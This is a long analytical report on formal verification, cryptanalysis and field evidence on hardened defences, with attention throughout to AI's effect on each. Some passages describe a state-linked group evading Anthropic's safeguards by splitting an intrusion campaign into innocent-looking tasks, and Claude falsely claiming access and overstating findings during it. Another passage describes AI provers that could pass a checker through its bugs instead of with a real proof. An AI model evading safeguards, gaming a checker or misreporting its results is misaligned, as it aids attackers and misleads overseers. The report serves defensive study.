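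Which unverified code matters depends on what the owner wants to protect. On the HACMS quadcopter, all of Linux was outside the proof, but a flaw in Linux could only destroy the camera application. An owner who needed the camera had little protection, while one who only needed the aircraft to keep flying could ignore millions of lines of Linux code, because seL4 isolated that code from the flight controls. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying the parts that isolate everything else rather than trying to verify it all.

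Real products often need features that do not yet have proofs. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, because of the hardware it used. The researchers accepted this because the mission computer and seL4 stood between it and the outside world. Neutrality, a company building a cloud-hosting service on seL4, reported the long-standing crash in seL4's Intel virtual-machine support. Cloud companies rely on virtual machines, so they may well want this support before anyone has proved it correct.

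Proofs can also impose conditions that users find inconvenient. Until 2026, seL4's secrecy proof required engineers to fix in advance how much processor time each group of programs would get, for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft has since implemented and proved a more flexible method. If users ignore such conditions, the proof no longer applies to their system, even though they are running verified code.

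### AI writes the proofs

Formal verification took a lot of labor. At the rate of seL4's original proof, a team of 11 people would need about a century to verify a million lines of C, not counting the work on tools. Fisher and colleagues therefore advised against verifying existing code and suggested writing new code and its proof together. They also cited an estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide in 2006.

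AI has changed this quickly. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, three times the length of seL4's original proof. Length is a poor measure of how much a proof establishes, since an AI may take a long route to a simple result. A proof of particular security properties can also be much weaker than a proof that a program does everything its users expect. Still, Claude proved these properties for existing libraries, the kind of target that Fisher and colleagues had advised against.

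AI is also helping to shrink the part of a verified system that users must take on trust. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor found in most PCs and servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Experts guided frontier AI models in producing it. The proof covers the machine code itself, so users don't have to trust the compiler. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues listed an accurate model of these processors among the field's unsolved problems.

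People still do some of the difficult work, or did earlier in the year. Ilya Sergey used Claude in a 39,000-line proof about a programming language for financial contracts, according to 2026 slides from the developers of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight. The slides also quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's encryption library, as saying that the team verifies code faster than it can write it.

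When proofs take less effort to produce, the specification matters more. One example is lean-zip, a compression library that Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, built over two months in 2026 with about 660 sessions of Claude Code. Its main theorem, reproduced in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), is that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original exactly. This is a strong guarantee against corrupting a user's files. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, and it does not cover files made by anything other than the library's own compressor, which are the files an attacker would probably send.

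Someone then set a Claude agent to test the library for a weekend, using tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code, much of which AI had written. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program depends on, and a way to make an unverified part of lean-zip stop working. Fonseca and colleagues had found bugs in the same kinds of places nine years earlier.

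### Faults in the checker

A proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it, and in July 2026 an AI-assisted proof exposed a fault in Lean's proof checker. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account. Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the same fault could have let Lean certify an insecure program as secure. The developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

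In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made Lean display a short, invalid proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

These bugs give little reason to doubt proofs written by people, because an honest author is very unlikely to hit one by accident. The risk is greater with an AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its answer. It may find a bug in the checker before it finds a real proof, and nobody will read 180 million lines to check. An attacker who supplied software with a proof attached could also look for such bugs on purpose. One remedy is to run the proof through a second checker written by different people. Isabelle, the proof software that the seL4 team uses, allows this with a small separate tool. Two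 checkers can still share a mistake, as layers of defence can, but a false proof would have to get past both.

### Frontier models and seL4

No one has published a test in which a frontier AI model attacks seL4's verified code or tries to break out of a partition that seL4 protects. The AI results from AISI, OpenAI and Irregular can't substitute for such a test, because none of their reports describes a target with a comparable proof.

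The closest case is an audit of seL4. When the seL4 team announced version 17.0.0 in late 2026, it thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of security and other issues. The release focused on configurations without proofs and on the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The team does not say whether an AI model found the problems, how long the search took, or how much of it examined the proved code, so the absence of reported flaws in that code is only slight evidence of its security. Still, the problems were where the team's earlier record would lead one to expect them.

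Repeating the second HACMS test would be much more informative. The testers would give a model administrator access to the Linux partition, full documentation and a large budget, and record which assumptions it tried to break. The test should run on real hardware, because a simulated processor might lack the weaknesses an attacker would need. If a model that could take over ordinary operating systems in hours failed, that would be good evidence that this kind of isolation holds up. If the model succeeded, the result would be even more useful, because the testers could see which assumption had failed.

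### From safe programs to safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend these methods to AI itself. *Provably safe systems* treats proof as a limit on any intelligence. Under their proposal, an AI would write software and a proof that it meets a human specification. People would not have to understand the software or trust the AI, because they could check the proof with a short, simple program. Special chips would run only code that had the right proof. The 2026 results make the proof-writing part of this proposal more plausible than it was in 2023, since AI can now write proofs on a scale that people never could.

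*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general version with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that its chance of failing is below some limit. This approach doesn't require a method that works for every possible program, so the impossibility results from computability theory don't rule it out.

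Critics think the world model is the weak point. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that a proof is about symbols and can guarantee a physical result only if the symbols match the world closely enough. Nobody has a model of the human body, for example, from which to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Nor can anyone prove from a document alone that a machine still matches its design after delivery, so people would have to keep inspecting it. The seL4 team accepts the general point and notes that mathematics can never check every assumption about the physical world.

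Supporters can reply that an incomplete model can be enough, because engineers can build in wide margins for what they don't know or restrict an AI to tasks for which good models exist. This is reasonable for a bridge or a heating system, where the physics is familiar and a cautious margin has few drawbacks. The reply is much less convincing for an AI that advises governments or designs medicines, since a margin wide enough to cover everything unknown might forbid every useful action.

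HACMS gives some support to each side. The verified kernel, which had to guarantee only properties of memory, messages and processor time, kept skilled attackers inside one partition for six weeks. The programme's specifications failed when they had to describe where an aircraft was allowed to fly and how quickly a vehicle could brake, and "harm to people" is harder to define than braking distance. Proofs are therefore much closer to providing a trustworthy container for an AI than to guaranteeing that its actions outside the container will be safe.

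## The record of attacks on cryptography

Formal verification can establish that encryption code follows its published algorithm, but not that the algorithm is hard to break. The one-time pad, a cipher that mixes a message with a random key of the same length, is provably unbreakable by any attacker, however capable, as long as the key stays secret and is used only once. In the 1940s Soviet agencies reused some of their pads, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. Keys that long are impractical for most purposes, and nobody has proved that the short-key ciphers in everyday use are secure.

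People trust those ciphers because attacks on them have failed for decades. Designers publish everything except the key, and researchers build careers on breaking one another's designs, so cryptography has the longest public record of skilled attackers trying to break careful defences.

The public record is incomplete because intelligence agencies rarely announce what they can break, so a cipher with no published break may still have been broken in secret. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, disclosed that the team had known about a powerful method of attack since 1974, had strengthened the cipher against it, and had kept quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Outside researchers did not publish the method until 1990.

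### Work factor

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who tries R keys a second needs

T = 2ⁿ / R

seconds to try them all, and half that on average. Each extra bit doubles the search. A million is almost exactly 2²⁰, so 20 extra bits cancel out a million-fold increase in the attacker's computing power.

A longer key adds very little work for the defender. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, which is about 40% more work. The attacker's search for the key takes 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, times as long. Few other controls add so much work for the attacker with so little for the defender. Layers of defence can also multiply an attacker's work, but only if they fail independently, whereas the bits of a properly random key are independent.

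The formula holds only where trying every key is the best attack. It does not hold for RSA, a public-key scheme from the 1970s that lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. As the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), RSA's security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem people have studied for about 350 years. Known factoring methods are far quicker than trying every possibility, so an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to match the strength of a 128-bit AES key.

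Because a scheme's work factor depends on the best attack anyone knows, more research can lower it but never raise it.

### Slow erosion

Computing power alone was enough to break DES. Its 56-bit key has about 72 million billion possible values, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. At that speed, searching all 128-bit keys would take about 120 billion billion years.

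MD5 and SHA-1 were broken mainly through better mathematics. Both are hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a digital signature on the harmless file will also be valid for the harmful one. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit fingerprint, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of files. That comes to 2⁶⁴ for MD5 and 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1.

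Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in a component of MD5 in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced full collisions in 2004, but many organisations kept using MD5. In 2012, 16 years after the first serious warning, investigators discovered that the Flame spyware had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature.

SHA-1 lasted longer. In 2005, Wang and two colleagues reduced the estimated work needed to find a collision to 2⁶⁹ computations, about 2,000 times less than brute force. Researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first collision in 2017, using about 2⁶³ computations. Defenders who started promptly had enough time to replace SHA-1 in the 12 years between the two results.

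AES has held up much better. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on the full 128-bit version that is only three to four times as fast as trying every key. An attacker who would otherwise need ten trillion years would still need about three trillion. Some attacks on the 256-bit version are much faster in theory, but they assume that the victim encrypts data under several keys related in a way the attacker has chosen, which a properly designed system does not allow.

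### Sudden collapse

SIKE was a public-key scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and related schemes if anyone builds large ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run an open competition since 2016 to find "post-quantum" replacements, and on 5 July 2022 it selected SIKE for a fourth round of study. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in 62 minutes on a single processor core.

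Longer keys added little protection. The strongest version of SIKE was supposed to be about 2¹²⁸ times as hard to break as the weakest, but the attack took only 20 times as long, about 21 hours. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Researchers had been breaking unusual variants of the scheme since 2017, but few people expected anyone to break the standard version.

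SIKE was one of many schemes broken in its competition. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein counted about half of the 69 first-round schemes as broken. He counted a scheme as broken if its weakest version turned out to be easier to break than 128-bit AES. AES is one of the designs that have withstood attack, so its record is a poor guide to how a new design will fare.

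### Computing power and insight

For each break, the table separates the contribution of better ideas from the computation that was still needed. The figures are approximate because a "step" means something different for each scheme. The SIKE estimate counts an hour on one core as 2⁴³ basic operations.

| Scheme | Steps by brute force | Steps in the published attack | Bits removed by ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
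| DES (1998) | 2⁵⁶ | 2⁵⁶ | 0 |
| AES, 128-bit key (2011) | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁶ | 2 |
| SHA-1 collision (2017) | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶³ | 17 |
| MD5 collision (2013) | 2⁶⁴ | 2¹⁸ | 46 |
| SIKE, weakest version (2022) | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁴³ | 85 |

Getting the same help against SIKE from hardware alone would have required a 2⁸⁵-fold increase in computing power, about 40 trillion trillion times.

Designers can plan for growth in computing power because they can measure its rate. If computing power doubles every two years, a margin of 70 bits would last 140 years. The no-limit claim is therefore false for practical purposes when an attacker's only advantage is more computing power. But designers cannot predict when a mathematical insight will lead to a new attack. Kani's theorem was in print for 25 years before anyone used it against SIKE, and no key length would have made the scheme both secure and practical.

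Defenders can still leave a safety margin against unknown attacks. The designers of AES used more rounds than any known attack could break, so a moderately better attack breaks only a version with fewer rounds. But they could not know whether a much better attack existed. In September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption is especially exposed to AI because it depends on unproven mathematical assumptions.

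AI also makes the two kinds of capability harder to separate, because a company can now use computing power on models that search for new ideas. A calculation based on trying keys doesn't account for that use.

### Failures around the mathematics

Most attackers don't need to break a cipher. In September 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed code that seemed to be causing warnings in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The change left a process number as almost the only source of randomness for new keys. For a given type of computer and key, the library could produce only 32,768 different keys, whatever length the user asked for. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in five and a half minutes. Debian disclosed the flaw in May 2008, and administrators had to replace every key made in the meantime.

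The algorithms were sound throughout. A user who chose a longer key in 2007 gained almost no security, because an attacker needed only about 2¹⁵ guesses to find it. People are another weak point. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, cites IBM as finding that human error causes most data breaches, and phishing-resistant login keys exist largely because people give their passwords to impostors. The strength of AES does not protect a company against attackers who get in by these other routes.

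### The AI results that are public

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improves on earlier attacks against a version of AES with fewer rounds. Neither affects any system in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours and that the AES attack covers seven of AES-128's ten rounds.

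These results resemble the record of human attacks. The model's attacks weakened HAWK, the newer design, more than AES, though NIST had been evaluating HAWK in public since 2023. Human researchers had already attacked seven rounds of AES by 2000, and the model made a seven-round attack faster but did not extend it to eight rounds.

Outsiders can check some claims of this kind more easily than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. If an attack would take longer than the age of the universe to run, a computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem correctly states the claim.

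On 30 November Anthropic published a further result, a quantum attack on some of the structured lattices that many post-quantum schemes rely on. Bellovin writes on SMBlog that running the attack would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

### The results that are not

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat" and urged the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster.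 The two assessments are compatible, because a weakness that takes years to exploit can still endanger information that must stay secret for decades.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described the discoveries in slightly more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. The table shows what was public on 7 December.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
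| Where are they? | In the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Do they threaten the public? | Not immediately, according to both companies |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No, according to both companies |
| Are they connected to Anthropic's lattice papers? | No, according to both companies |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Withheld |
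| How do the attacks work, and how much computation do they need? | Withheld |
| Exactly when did the companies find them? | Withheld |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Not stated |

Without a work factor, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries are more like the slow decline of SHA-1 or the collapse of SIKE. NIST's statement does not settle this, because it appears to assess only the published lattice work, as Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods it had not approved for government use, but lack of approval does not show that a method has been broken.

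Journalists have reported more than the companies or the government have confirmed. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' joint statement does not mention the request. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources for its account of the restrictions the NSA was considering. According to Soghoian, the same report describes a shutdown that the NSA had already imposed, as well as proposed rules that would require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings.

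VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, breaking encryption now depends less on waiting for someone's insight and more on how much a company decides to spend. The report is second-hand, and the companies have not said this publicly.

### Whether to slow the research

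Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, responded on 4 December with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She argues that, on the evidence so far, the mathematical foundations of digital security are not crumbling. She supports careful disclosure when an attack could threaten working systems, but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. AI might also help prove how much work breaking a scheme must take, which would replace some of today's assumptions. Goldwasser declares in the article that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

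The history mostly supports Goldwasser. Open research gave users of SHA-1 a 12-year warning and exposed SIKE before many people depended on it. But Microsoft had not finished replacing MD5, so Flame's makers could still exploit a weakness that researchers had been publicising for years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

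The replacements carry their own risk. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. One precaution is to use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, so the 2022 attack would not by itself have exposed that traffic.

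A general improvement in AI's mathematical ability could threaten both methods at once, so they are more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. The same is true of two intrusion detectors that share a blind spot. Using both methods is still safer than using either alone.

Neither precaution protects messages that an adversary has already copied. A software maker can patch a flaw before anyone exploits it, but nobody can re-encrypt the adversary's copy. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while most people will not care if someone reads their shopping history 75 years from now.

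## Field data on hardened products and real intrusions

Attackers in the field choose their own targets, and few of them try to break the cipher. Their behaviour provides evidence that no cyber range can, because the users, defenders and money are all real. Most of this evidence lists only successful attacks. A few companies can also count the attacks that failed, which makes their figures much more useful.

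### Log-in checks against three kinds of attacker

Google asks for extra proof of identity when a sign-in attempt looks suspicious. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 kinds of proof, using more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts from between February and May 2018. The attempts came from bots that tried stolen passwords automatically, phishers who trick people in bulk into typing their passwords on fake pages, and targeted attackers who pursue one chosen person.

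The table gives the share of attempts that some of these checks blocked, with the margin of error where it is more than five percentage points.

| Extra proof | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the place of the last log-in | 100% (±28) | 10% | – |
| Giving the account's phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Code in a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
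| Prompt on the user's own phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Blocked both of two attacks |

Each row compares different attackers against the same control, and the better-measured rows support the claim that more capable attackers succeed more often. Text-message codes failed against 4% of phishing attempts and 24% of targeted ones, while phone prompts failed against 1% and 10%. Doerfler and colleagues think targeted attackers probably have better tools and more time for each victim. They suggest that phone prompts do better because the prompts show the victim where the sign-in is coming from. A text message contains only a code, which a deceived person can type into a fake page.

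The difference between these checks matters more when attackers keep trying. Google's *New research* (2019), a summary of the same study, describes criminals who charge about $750 to break into one account and may persist for more than a month. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would get past text-message codes 75% of the time and phone prompts 41% of the time. These figures are probably too high, since a victim who sees through one fake message may be warier of the next.

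The study's hard barrier is the security key, a small device that checks the website's address before it responds. A fake page has the wrong address, so the key gives it nothing to pass on, however convincing the page looks to a person. But the key's perfect score is based on very few attempts. An attacker who succeeded 75% of the time would still fail twice in a row one time in 16. Google also reports that no user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation, but it doesn't say how many such users there were. The way the key works is a better reason for confidence than these results. It
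 blocks only phishing, though, and does nothing about malware on a computer where the user has already signed in.

The other block rates may overstate how well the controls work. Doerfler and colleagues counted an attempt as blocked whenever the attacker did not answer correctly, even if the attacker skipped the question or left. Targeted attackers skipped 43% of the phone prompts, and more determined attackers might have passed some of those prompts. The sample also includes only attackers Google already knew how to identify.

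Google cannot demand the strongest proof of identity from everyone. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. People with no phone or backup address on record get weaker questions, so phishers can break into many accounts that a phone prompt would have protected.

### Removing a class of flaws

A memory-safe program cannot read or write memory outside the area meant for it, or memory it has already released. The compiler for Rust, a newer language than C and C++, rejects most code that could break this rule. Google has been writing more and more of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust.

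Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with more than 70% in each year from 2019 to 2021. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws increased.

Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, which it fixed before release. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the rate of such discoveries is unlikely to be above about 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it. If nine out of ten of its flaws were still hidden, the rate would be about 2 per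 million lines, or 500 times lower than for C and C++.

Sceptics point to the roughly 200,000 lines of Rust code, about 4% of the total, in which programmers have switched off some of the compiler's checks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain around 200 flaws. Only one has been found, which suggests they are much safer.

The one flaw was in an image library, and a second layer of defence would have contained it. Android's default memory allocator puts forbidden zones around some blocks of memory, which turned a potential attack into a crash. (A gap in Google's crash reports then slowed the engineers who were investigating.)

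Moving to Rust is an example of Anderson's second way to overcome the attacker's advantage, a single change that removes a whole class of bugs. Attackers can't exploit memory errors that have been removed, however skilled they are. But these figures are counts of flaws rather than attacks, and other kinds of flaw remain. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user. A year of updates that large could also change the proportions that Google reported for 2025.

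### Zero-days in real attacks

Another way to judge hardened products is to count the zero-days used against them, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's yearly count.

| Zero-days used in attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Operating systems, including those of phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
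| Phone operating systems only | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Used by financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rise from 78 to 90 could easily be chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, two years would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

A rise in the count is also not clearly good or bad for defenders. Several phone attacks in 2025 linked three or more flaws, partly because newer protections had closed off simpler methods. Better protection can therefore raise the count even when the number of attacks stays the same, since five attacks that each need three flaws add 15 to the count, rather than the five they would add if each needed only one. Researchers also uncovered more complete chains in 2025 than before, which raised the count without any change in what attackers did.

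Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 zero-days, a record low. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at hiding. The browser sandbox escapes they analysed all exploited the underlying operating system or hardware, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

Meanwhile, attackers have been turning to softer targets. Software and equipment for businesses accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, the highest share yet. Just over half of the zero-days that Google traced to state espionage groups were in security appliances and network edge devices, such as routers. Many of these flaws came from basic mistakes, such as failing to check user input. Most edge devices can't run the software that detects intruders, so the count of 14 edge-device zero-days is probably too low.

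About 35% of the 2025 zero-days were memory-safety flaws, so attackers would still have had about 58 other zero-days if every affected product had been fully memory-safe.

For the first time, Google traced more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies' customers need no technical skill. Money is part of an attacker's capability, so the price of an exploit is another possible measure of a defence's strength.

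### What a phone exploit costs

Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits and resells them to governments, offered up to $3 million for a way into an iPhone in 2019. In 2024 it offered $5 million to $7 million. Inflation alone would have raised the 2019 figure to about $3.7 million.

A rising exploit price suggests a stronger control because sellers have to cover their costs. Suppose a team costs $200,000 a month and completes one working exploit every ten months on average. It must charge at least $2 million per exploit to break even. If a new mitigation doubles that time, the break-even price rises to $4 million.

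Several other things could raise the price just as much:

- More governments may want spyware, or have more money to spend on it.
- Sellers may leave the market because of sanctions or legal risk.
- Manufacturers may outbid the brokers. Apple doubled its own top reward for reporting a flaw to $2 million in 2025.
- A broker may advertise a high price for publicity and seldom pay it.

Supply matters as well. In 2020 Zerodium, a rival broker, stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many.

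Better defence can even lower the price of an exploit. If Apple finds and fixes flaws faster, each exploit works for a shorter time and is worth less to a buyer, who then needs more of them. Greater attacker capability should also lower the price of an exploit for an unchanged phone. If AI let the team in the example finish in one month instead of ten, the team could break even at $200,000. A sharp fall in prices after 2026, with no fall in demand, would therefore be good evidence that AI had weakened these defences.

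### Apple's memory protection

In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection built into its newest processors, to make phone exploits more expensive. It arrived with the iPhone 17, according to TechRadar. The processor labels blocks of memory and stops a program that tries to use a block without the matching label. Apple combined this with software that keeps different types of data apart, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Apple spent five years on the work and aimed it at spyware that costs millions of dollars to develop.

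That makes it a well-engineered control, with a threat model on record before anyone attacked it. Apple's researchers also found that it would disrupt every publicly known exploit chain against recent iPhone software. The test was useful but easy, because the exploit writers had not designed their chains to survive the new protection.

In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit of its kind to get past the protection on a Mac. The exploit combines two vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. One of Calif's researchers found the vulnerabilities on 25 April with help from Claude Mythos Preview, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May.

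Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types. Getting past a new mitigation still took human expertise. Nobody tested what the same team could do in a week without the model, so it is unclear how much difference the AI made. The attack also needed an existing foothold on the machine, and a spyware maker attacking an iPhone remotely would first have to gain one.

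One exploit that took experts a week does not mean that Apple's five years of work failed. Calif itself points out that the protection was never meant to stop every attack. Apple wanted to rule out most memory-safety flaws as a way in and make the rest harder to use, and this exploit is compatible with that aim. It does count against the hope that the protection would be a hard barrier. It also fits the expectation that such mitigations will protect less well against experts with strong models, though it is only one case.

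### Intrusions that AI carried out

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how people set the goals while the model did most of the work, from exploring networks to collecting data. The group broke the job into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work, so that Anthropic's safeguards would not recognise the attack.

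Anthropic reported that the group succeeded in a small number of cases, but gave no exact figure. If four attacks succeeded, the success rate was about 13%. Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, because little is public about the targets' defenses. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts as it found them, which may have ended some attacks early.

The campaign was a weak test of hardened systems. The attackers used familiar open-source tools rather than new techniques, and put their effort into connecting the tools to the model. Claude often claimed access it did not have or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results, which slowed the campaign. The models of late 2026 may make fewer such mistakes.

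A year later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers use automated programs originally made for red teams, together with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

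None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the agency believes established good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks took services offline and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. The programs work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders who are watching can easily detect them, although future versions may be quieter.

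Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials had said three weeks earlier that they had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements can both be true, because attackers can get in with leaked old passwords or a forgotten access key, without using a newly discovered flaw. AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced some attacks that people would otherwise have carried out by hand. The agency published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was or how much of it came from better detection.

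The November reports are good evidence that AI makes attacks on neglected systems faster and cheaper. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts gains in speed, scale and efficiency but little change in what attackers want. The reports are much weaker evidence about well-engineered controls, because these attackers seldom faced them. Martin notes that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch.

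### Why few breaches of hardened systems prove little

It is tempting to conclude from all this that hardened systems hold, since nearly every reported victim had left something undone. But the number of breaches on record depends on more than the strength of the defence. On average it is

B = A × s × q

where A is the number of attacks, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, and q is the chance that somebody notices and discloses a success. Only s measures how well the controls work.

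Attackers keep A low for strong targets by avoiding them. Suppose there are 900 ordinary companies and 100 hardened ones, and an attack on either kind has a 20% chance of success. Attackers assume the hardened companies are harder to breach, so they aim 990 of their 1,000 attacks at the ordinary ones. On average, they breach ordinary companies 198 times and hardened ones twice. Per company, the hardened ones appear to be 11 times as safe, although their controls are no better. Deterring attackers is a real benefit, but it may disappear if AI makes attacks so cheap that attackers can try everyone.

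q is also lower for the best attackers, because they are harder to notice. Suppose ordinary criminals make 100 attempts, 10% succeed, and 80% of those successes become public. They add eight breaches to the record. If a spy agency makes ten attempts, 60% succeed, and 10% of those successes become public, it adds fewer than one on average. The public record would then consist almost entirely of the criminals' breaches, even though the agency had broken into six organisations.

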